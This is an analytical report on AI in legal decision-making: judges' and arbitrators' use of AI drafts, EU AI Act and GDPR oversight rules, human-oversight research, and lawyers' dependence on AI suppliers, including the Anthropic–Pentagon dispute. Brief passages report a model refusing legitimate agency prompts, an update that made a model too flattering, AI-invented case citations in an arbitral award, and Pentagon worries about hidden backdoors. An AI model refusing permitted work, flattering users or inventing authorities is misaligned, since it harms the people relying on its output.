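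All these models are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The study also didn't test human judges, so nobody knows whether a tired judge would score better than 60%. Human judges also have well-documented weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which results varied enormously between judges even though the courts assigned the cases at random.

### Where the rules draw the line

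The rules mostly distinguish between helping with a decision and making it. New York's courts let a judge delegate drafting but not judgment. The federal courts' interim guidance, sent to all federal judges in July 2025, warns against delegating decisions to AI and tells users to verify everything it produces, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). It also urges extreme caution on new legal questions. California's SB 574 includes a rule on delegation by arbitrators. The EU classifies AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk.

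A Canadian case shows how a court can enforce this line. The operator of a care home in Montreal claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority for places it had kept available without pay. In August 2025 an arbitrator rejected the claim because the operator had given notice of the dispute years after the contract's 90-day limit. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award at the claimants' request in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). This seems to be the first time a national court has set aside an award drafted with AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

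The arbitrator had supported his own reasoning with one article, three court decisions and one earlier award, none of which existed. Justice Sheehan held that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result. Expert evidence was not needed to prove that he had used AI. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to a decision by him. Sheehan wrote that researchers and clerks may help an arbitrator, so long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons.

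The result of the award may well have been right. Sheehan pointed to a real appeal decision that had upheld a similar notice requirement in a building contract. He annulled the award anyway, because the invented authorities were central to it and checking them might have changed the arbitrator's mind. A new arbitrator will hear the dispute and could reject the claim again. Sheehan added that an award with only minor AI use might survive, and that an appeal court might uphold a correct ruling despite such a flaw.

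The weakness of this approach is that the evidence of delegation was the fake citations. An arbitrator who had a better AI tool write the whole award, citing real cases, would have delegated just as much without leaving that evidence. As the tools improve, courts will catch fewer people who break this rule, and compliance will depend more on honesty.

Parties can also agree to use AI openly. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. Both sides must choose it. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing it.

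This fits the reasoning in the Quebec case quite well, since the parties get the procedure they agreed to. The human reviewer may still rely too heavily on the draft, but two building companies can decide that a quick, cheap ruling is worth that risk. Consent means much less if a company puts AI arbitration into the standard terms its customers click through. Consent can't justify the practice in courts, because a defendant doesn't choose to be sued and can't pick the judge.

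### Can a draft settle the case?

Sheehan's judgment contains a good argument against separating drafting from deciding. It quotes an observation from an earlier appeal ruling that people who decide cases often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to write down the reasons for it. A judge who lets AI write the reasons loses that test of her first impression. She can read the draft carefully and find nothing wrong, because a competent draft for the other side would have looked just as sound. In close cases like the 15 that Suttle and Lillis used, both drafts would be defensible.

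A summary can have the same effect if it leaves out the fact that should have decided the case. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle says that a model that only does research and case analysis still shapes what the human decides. The British government has announced AI legal assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which handles serious criminal cases.

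Defenders of judges' use of AI usually reply that judges have relied on human clerks for generations. The Los Angeles court compares its tool to the research attorneys who already summarise and draft for judges. But Nathan Hochman, the county's chief prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that a clerk's tentative ruling already greatly influences a judge who hasn't taken a position, and he worries that an AI draft will do the same.

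The reply is right about first impressions, since there is no obvious reason why a clerk's draft should sway a judge less than an AI's. A judge who trusts her clerk may question the clerk's draft even less. The worry that AI drafts take the decision away from the judge therefore also applies to many rulings that clerks wrote.

But a clerk differs from an AI tool much as a paralegal differs from an agent. She can explain her doubts about a draft, and she works slowly enough for the judge to question her. A judge with 2,000 cases a year will be tempted to accept every draft the tool produces. A clerk's blind spots affect the judges she works for, while one AI tool may already be drafting for courts in ten states. If it tends to undervalue one kind of claim, people with that claim may lose in all of them. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, answers that people can test a machine for bias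 more easily than a human. He is probably right, which is a good reason to publish the tests.

The simplest safeguard is for the judge to read the papers and write down a provisional result before she opens the AI draft. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues support this order. This safeguard gives up much of the time AI saves, so courts might reserve it for cases where someone's liberty, home or children are at stake. In other cases, a judge could ask for two drafts, one for each side, which would be a lot of work for a clerk but takes almost no extra effort with AI. She could also run the tool twice with the briefs in opposite order and decide the case without it if the result changes.

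It also helps that California's civil judges often publish a tentative ruling before the hearing, so both sides can challenge its mistakes while the judge can still change it. This restores some of the adversarial check that a finished ruling lacks. The practice would work better if the parties knew when AI had written the draft, because they would know which kinds of error to look for.

When the defendant never appears, AI may be more useful for checking the plaintiff's papers than for drafting the ruling. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that compares a request for default judgment with a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. They tested it with 66 law students, who had more time than court staff usually do. On requirements that took a lot of searching through documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.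 The gains were smaller on other requirements. Still, a busy clerk can easily overlook a missing document, and in these cases there is no opposing lawyer to point it out.

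## What do laws that require a human overseer demand?

Laws that require a human overseer mostly demand that a suitable person be able to correct the AI system, and rarely demand proof that the person does so. The most detailed is the EU AI Act of 2024, which divides oversight duties between the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, and the deployer, who uses it in their work. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which face the strictest rules short of a ban because of what people use them for.

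Suppose a small claims court in the EU buys a tool that reads both sides' papers and drafts the judgment. The tool is high-risk, so the supplier and the court will both have oversight duties once these rules apply in December 2027.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires the supplier to make the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The supplier can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the court to take, or both. The people the court assigns to oversee the system must then be able to do five things.

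The judge must be able to understand the tool's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly, but doesn't need to know how the model works inside. A supplier that tested the tool on unpaid invoices but hardly at all on disputes between neighbours should tell the court. This level of understanding is roughly the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, though the Act doesn't settle how much knowledge is enough.

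She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The figure doesn't show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether they would have done better alone, but it suggests that a printed warning won't be enough. A supplier could do more by hiding the draft until the judge has entered a provisional result.

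The supplier and the judge share responsibility for interpreting the output correctly. If the tool marks a finding as "85% confident", the supplier should explain what the number measures. The judge should know that a link next to a sentence shows only that a source exists.

The judge must be free to ignore the tool in any particular case, or to override or reverse its output. The supplier can easily allow this by letting her delete the draft and start from a blank page. The court may find it harder to give her that freedom. If it sets monthly targets on the assumption that judges accept most drafts, she can't reject many and still meet them.

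Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or halt the system "in a safe state", using a stop button or similar control. This requirement adds little for a drafting tool but matters for an AI agent. If a clerk stops an agent after it has sent 20 summonses with the wrong hearing date, the court is safe only if the clerk can see who received them and send those people a correction.

The Act requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which lets suppliers argue that a simple tool needs less. Official technical standards are supposed to limit that argument, and the law presumes that a supplier who follows them complies. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

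Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Yet EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the court's own duties as the system's deployer. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If the court has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the regulator. It would also have to tell the parties that it uses the tool, and keep the tool's logs for at least six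 months. An appeal can take longer than that, so a sensible court would keep the logs until the case is over.

These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. Authority gives the judge causal power, while competence and training give her epistemic access. "Support" could help with self-control if it includes enough time to do the work. The list doesn't cover her intentions, such as whether she wants to find mistakes when her targets reward speed.

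The bigger weakness is that Article 26 sets no minimum for any of this and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A court could give a well-trained judge 60 drafts to review a day, at eight minutes each, and still claim to comply.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but these duties seem to be unchanged. The Commission's current text marks no change to Article 14, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists neither article among the main changes. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* also describes the core requirements as unchanged.

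### Which legal tools are high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. In May 2026 the European Commission set out how it reads that entry in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A companion part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

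A tool's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so a supplier can't avoid that class by promising that a judge will check every draft. The supplier can claim an exemption if the tool performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for a later assessment, improves work that a human has already finished, or detects unusual patterns in past decisions. The supplier judges for itself whether the tool qualifies, but a tool that profiles people never qualifies.

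The table applies these rules to some common tools, mostly using examples from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| What the tool does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, even in a small claim | High-risk |
| Picks precedents from the facts of a case and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk |
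| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's own draft for factual questions it missed | Exempt |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Not covered |
| Helps a lawyer prepare documents for the court | Not covered |

The exemption for checking a judge's own draft is well chosen because it favours tools that a judge uses after forming her own view, which is safer than using them before.

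The Commission's view that a timeline organises evidence without evaluating it is harder to defend. Someone or something has to decide which events are important enough to include, so a timeline can leave out the decisive fact just as a summary can. Search tools are difficult to classify too. A public database that accepts ordinary language and summarises its results is exempt, while a tool that suggests precedents from the facts of a case is probably high-risk. But a judge who pastes the facts of her case into the database's search box may get much the same help as she would from the other tool.

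The European Commission would assess linked components together, including coordinating AI agents, if their joint output influences a decision. Suppliers therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into parts that look harmless. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because a judge's intern uses it for research, since its maker never intended it for courts. But if a court formally adopted such a chatbot to draft judgments, the court might become the provider under Article 25 of the Act and so take on design duties for a model it didn't build.

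The tools that private lawyers use for their clients mostly fall outside the high-risk class, because lawyers don't act on behalf of a court. A law firm has no Article 26 duties for the AI that writes its briefs, though it will have them for AI that ranks its job applicants. This is reasonable for briefs, since a judge reads them before they have any effect, but less reassuring for contracts and advice, where only professional rules protect clients.

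### When does a human's involvement count?

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a human makes the final decision, but an older protection in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, depends on whether a human is involved. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

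Because the law covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations are tempted to have an employee click "approve" at the end of the process. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

In 2023 the Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

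The same reasoning could apply elsewhere when officials sign nearly everything a tool recommends, because the tool has in effect already decided. But the court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. A rate near 100% is an easy case, while the Dane County trial, where judges followed 70% of the recommendations, would be a hard one.

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The test improves on "solely" because it directly addresses cases where a person merely rubber-stamps a decision, though it sets no minimum time or required evidence. The Act also gave organisations more freedom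 to automate significant decisions, provided they tell the person about the decision, let that person respond and provide a human review on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

California took a different approach in SB 1120, a law on health insurers that took effect in January 2025. Insurers may use AI when they review requests for treatment, but AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can decide whether care is medically necessary.

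A rule that a physician must make the decision is clear, but a physician can sign a refusal without reading the file. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the software was simple sorting technology that helped it pay doctors faster. SB 1120 is meant to prevent such refusals by requiring the reviewer to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in a second. Enforcing that requirement would take records of how long reviewers spend on each case and what they open.

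### Can people do what these laws assume?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, reviews 41 such policies. Green objects that people are usually bad at the oversight these policies require, because they often can't tell good algorithmic advice from bad. He also objects that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

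Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before anyone approved the system.

Requiring proof could delay tools that are better than the overworked officials they would help, and nobody asked for such proof about the officials. An experiment can also take months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. These are real drawbacks, but they are easier to justify for a system that will affect thousands of people. If an agency can't spare the time to test its reviewers on a few hundred old cases, it has little basis for telling the public that those reviewers are a safeguard.

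Green's objection is strongest when the human's job is to catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a human may also be there to take over in an emergency, give reasons, take responsibility, treat the person affected with respect, slow the process down, or preserve a job. They complain that lawmakers seldom say which of these they want, and warn that adding a human to a machine can combine the weaknesses of both.

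A human overseer can matter even without catching errors. If a lawyer signs a brief without reading it, the court can still fine the lawyer for its mistakes. Requiring a physician to personally refuse each treatment might protect patients even if the physician rarely changes the result, because an insurer can't hire enough physicians to refuse everything. The Cigna story suggests that this protection disappears if one physician can refuse 50 requests at once.

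Overseers can also be careless, biased or under pressure from their employer. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Oxford legal scholar Johann Laux responds to this problem with an idea from democratic theory, that officials' power should be limited because nobody can be sure they will use it well. He suggests, among other things, that overseers should justify their decisions, serve limited terms, decide in groups and answer to outside review.

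The second set of overseers may need checking too, and the checking has to stop somewhere, but they are still useful because they see different information from the first. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a system designer watches for falling accuracy across many patients. In the small claims court, a single judge can't tell that the tool undervalues tenants' claims by 10%, but someone who reads 500 of its drafts might.

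### Why keep a human if the AI is more accurate?

Adding a human overseer can worsen a good AI system's results. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the human was better alone, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The experiments used older systems, so AI probably outperforms people on more tasks today.

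Suppose an AI system decides 95 of 100 cases correctly. Its overseer catches two of the five errors but also overturns 5% of the correct decisions, or nearly five, so accuracy falls to about 92%. To improve accuracy, she would have to overturn fewer than about one in 47 correct decisions. That limit gets stricter as the system improves. If the system is 99% accurate and she still catches 40% of its errors, the limit is about one in 250.

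Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A court that measured how well each judge's overrides turned out could limit the power to override to the judges who use it well, though it would be awkward to exclude most of them.

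For most judges in that study, then, the argument for human decisions has to rest on something other than accuracy. One common basis is accountability, since people can question, discipline or dismiss an official but not a program. This shows that someone must be responsible for the system, but not that a person has to decide every case, because the law could hold the agency liable for whatever its software does.

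The right to contest a decision is a better argument for human review. A person who objects often brings something new, such as a letter the system didn't have, and human judgment is most likely to help in those cases. But this mainly supports human review for people who ask for it, and many won't. KFF, a US health research group, found that patients with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. California's approach makes more sense given how few patients appeal, since a physician has to consider the refusal before the patient receives it.

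The argument from dignity is that a person facing something as serious as prison or the loss of a child should be heard by someone who can understand what it means to them. This argument is strong in such cases but weak for a parking fine. But if human judges wrongly jailed three more people in every hundred than an AI system would, those three might not feel that anyone had respected their dignity. It's reasonable to accept some loss of accuracy so that a human decides the gravest cases, but whoever defends that choice should be willing to estimate the loss. A judge who signs the AI's draft after a glance doesn't give the person a real hearing, even though accuracy is still lost.

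### What would show that an overseer is effective?

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see whether a company has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether she can do the job. He is right that certificates and job titles are weak evidence of that, and how often she overrides the system isn't much better. If she never overrides it, the system may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. Better evidence would have to come from tests.

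Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a human takes over when the system fails. The small claims court could test this by switching its tool off for a week without warning and checking whether the judges still produce sound judgments on time.

The next level is error detection. The court could test its judges by planting mistakes in AI drafts of old cases and having them review the drafts under ordinary working conditions. A law firm could test its juniors the same way. The court would count the mistakes the judges caught and the correct passages they changed for the worse. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a judge catches 18 mistakes out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the whole court catches 180 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%, which is enough to assess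 the court's arrangements but not each judge.

The most demanding level is synergy, where the human and the AI together do better than either alone. To test this, the court would randomly assign similar cases to the tool alone, to judges alone and to judges with the tool. Experienced judges would grade the results without knowing which group produced them. Graders would sometimes disagree about the right answer, so the court should use two or three per case and report how often they differed.

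None of these tests would show whether a human reviewer gives people a fair chance to contest a decision. To assess that, an agency could publish how many people ask for a review, how long they wait and how often the result changes. It could also ask them, including those who lost, whether the reviewer dealt with what they said.

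## How much control do professionals have over their AI suppliers?

Professionals can choose an AI supplier and leave it, but they have very little control over the system while they use it. A lawyer is responsible for the brief she signs, but the supplier decides what to train the system on, which requests it refuses, and when to update or withdraw it.

A lawyer often depends on two suppliers for an AI research tool. The company that sells the tool may rent the underlying model from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The developer trains the model, while the seller chooses the case database and writes the standing instructions that the model follows. Either company can change the answers the lawyer gets, but she has a contract only with the seller.

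A supplier's safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A defence lawyer in a poisoning case might get similar refusals when she asks for a summary of the toxicology evidence, and she would probably wait longer for a fix than a federal agency would.

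Other industries have the same problem. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers rely on AI, and 10 said they had to trust that other companies were compliant without being able to check. Some added that even a site visit could not confirm it. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but a law firm has no obvious way to check its suppliers more reliably.

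### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest human operator. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes that this can happen by accident or by design.

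One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. The operators trusted the light, and much of the blame fell on them.

Most of the lawyers whom courts have fined over AI don't fit this description. The lawyer in Flycatcher could have opened the cases he cited, and no supplier stopped him. It better fits a junior lawyer who gets two hours from a partner to check 60 citations from a tool the firm chose. It also fits a lawyer who tests a tool carefully and then gets a different model without knowing it.

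There is still a good reason to hold the signing lawyer responsible for a brief. She is the last person to see it before the court does, and if she shared that responsibility with the supplier, each might leave the checking to the other. But the law could hold her responsible to the client while also making the supplier liable to her for changes that only the supplier could have prevented.

### When the model changes after the test

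The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to check a tool's output less if she has already tested the tool. Suppose she compares 300 contracts with a tool's summaries and finds no errors. The supplier then replaces the model without telling her, and the new one gets 4% of summaries wrong. Her test was sound, but its results don't apply to the new model.

She may take a long time to notice. If she uses 100 summaries a month and spot-checks five of them, she has about a 19% chance of finding an error in a given month. On average, it would take her more than five months to find the first one, and by then the tool would have produced over 20 faulty summaries.

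The best-known evidence that models change under the same name is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its computer code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The code itself had not got worse, but the change caused problems for anyone whose software relied on the old format. A contract tool could fail similarly if an update shortened its summaries and they began to leave out exceptions.

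Developers have reported later cases themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. A lawyer who asked that week whether her argument was sound may have got a more favourable answer than the argument deserved. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems that ran Claude had made some of its answers worse over the previous weeks, although the model itself had not changed. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, and the company's own tests had not caught the problem.

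Comparable data on legal tools seem to be missing because existing studies test each tool only once. Williams finds that New York's guidance tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, which places the heaviest burden on the organisations with the least time. The state's court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

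A lawyer can detect changes in a tool much faster if she reuses the same test. She could save 50 contracts, write down the correct answers to a few specific questions about each, and run the contracts through the tool every week. A tool that gets 4% of contracts wrong would make at least one mistake on the set 87% of the time. A bar association could run such a test on the most popular tools and publish the results, so that thousands of small firms would not each have to do it.

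### Could the client sue the supplier?

The EU has the most developed rules on what AI suppliers owe others, but they offer little help to a client who loses a case because of a faulty brief.

The AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and any changes planned in advance. A court that buys a tool for drafting judgments will have a right to this information from December 2027. Most law firms won't, because the tools lawyers use for clients generally fall outside the high-risk class. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them. The seller of a research tool therefore receives information about the model that the lawyer using the tool may never see.

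The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, goes further. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Bauer notes that the directive adds duties to disclose evidence, and that courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a product was sound when they released it. They lose this defence if the defect comes from an update within their control, which is the right rule for products that change after sale.

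Under the directive, however, individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. They can't claim for a purely financial loss, and companies can't claim at all.

Suppose a homeowner loses a €50,000 claim against her builder because her lawyer's AI-written brief relied on an overruled case. Her loss is purely financial, so the directive doesn't help her. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour because of faulty scanning software might have a claim under it, because the harm is physical. The homeowner could still try to sue the supplier for negligence under national law. She would have to prove the supplier was at fault, and the supplier would reply that a lawyer had read and signed the brief.

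The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a supplier's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned.

The homeowner probably lost little when the proposal was withdrawn. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice. Her lawyer decided to file the brief, so the lawyer's review, which is meant to protect the client, would have shielded the supplier from liability.

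The homeowner can therefore claim only against her lawyer, who can then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract. Business software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, so a lawyer who pays €100 a month might recover €1,200 of the €50,000. A higher cap would help only if the supplier could pay. Bauer describes insurance exclusions for generative AI from January 2026 that could leave a supplier with only its own money to cover a claim.

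### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even a customer as powerful as the US military has worried about its supplier's influence. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

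In early March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. An internal memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic added data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the prompts. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and to change it Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

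A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. The law covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority read this to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

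The government's side has a serious argument. It is dangerous for an army to discover in the middle of an operation that its software won't carry out an order, and no test can cover every order in advance. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The institute also holds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

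Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like sabotage, which the same sentence mentions. Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the ruling could apply to any software company that can push updates or cut off a customer for not paying.

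The majority described a supplier's influence accurately, but that influence is a weak reason to exclude one supplier. Every developer trains its models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic. The California judge attributed the government's actions to Anthropic's criticism, while the appeals court attributed them to the failed contract talks. Even if the appeals court is right, a contract dispute may not make a company a security risk.

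The appeals ruling was still in force in November. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

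People who had no part in the dispute also lost their tools. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. A law firm that works on Pentagon contracts may now have to check whether any of its software, including products from other companies, runs on Claude.

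### What can a firm do?

A law firm has less protection than the Pentagon had. It usually can't test a new model before the supplier switches to it, and its prompts often pass through the supplier's servers. The firm has four main ways to gain some control, and all of them have drawbacks.

A law firm can ask for better contract terms, such as 30 days' notice of any model change, a chance to test the new version first, and a higher cap on liability. Asking takes little more than negotiating time, but a small firm will usually have to accept the standard terms. Even the Pentagon, with an agreement worth up to $200 million, could not get the terms it wanted. The seller of a legal tool may also be unable to promise notice of changes that its own model supplier doesn't announce. Certificates may not fully replace such promises, since two of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed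 described financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance.

A firm can also insist on a fixed model version. Developers offer dated versions to business customers who connect their own software, but rarely to people who use the ordinary chat window. A fixed version keeps the lawyer's test results relevant for longer, but the case database, the seller's instructions and the systems that run the model can still change, so she still needs to repeat the test occasionally. The firm also misses improvements, and when the developer eventually retires the old version, the firm has to test its replacement. If the original test involved reading 300 contracts at 15 minutes each, it took 75 hours. Checking new summaries against the saved answers might take three minutes each, or 15 hours in total.

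A second supplier gives the firm an alternative if the first one raises its prices, has an outage or gets into a dispute with the government. It can also provide a second opinion. But the firm has to pay for two subscriptions, check two sets of confidentiality terms and test two tools. Before paying, it should ask which model each product uses. Bauer emphasises that an AI checker built on the same model as the drafter will share some of its errors. If two tools are each wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in 2,500. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on about one in 100.

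A firm has the most control when it runs a model on its own machines. The supplier can't change or withdraw a downloaded model, and client files can stay in the building. But a server for the largest models can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the firm needs someone to maintain and secure it. Downloadable models are often weaker than the best hosted ones, which could mean more errors to catch. The developer still chose how to train the model, so the firm inherits any bias from training. The firm will probably still pay for an outside case database.

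A large firm with very sensitive files may find its own machines worth the money. A lawyer who practises alone should probably start with the saved test and a second supplier she can switch to within a day. She would still have no say over what her suppliers do, but she would find out sooner and be able to leave.

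## How far behind the technology does legislation arrive?

Legislation on lawyers' use of AI arrives about three and a half years late. The Mata sanctions of June 2023 made it widely known that chatbots invent cases. California's SB 574, apparently the first state statute on how lawyers may use generative AI, takes effect on January 1, 2027, long after judges and bar associations acted.

| Response | Date | Months after Mata | What AI could do by then |
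|---|---|---|---|
| First standing orders by individual judges | May and June 2023 | 0 | Pass a bar exam, but usually answer legal questions from memory |
| California State Bar's first guidance | November 2023 | 5 | Take in a document of about 300 pages |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | July 2024 | 13 | Look up real cases before answering, in specialised tools that still made many mistakes |
| California's court rule on AI policies | September 2025 | 26 | Research a question online for several minutes and write a report with sources |
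| New York's Part 161 | June 2026 | 35 | Work for hours as an agent, for example checking a brief against a case database |
| California's SB 574 | January 2027 | 42 | Often finish, as an agent, software work that takes a skilled person a day or more |

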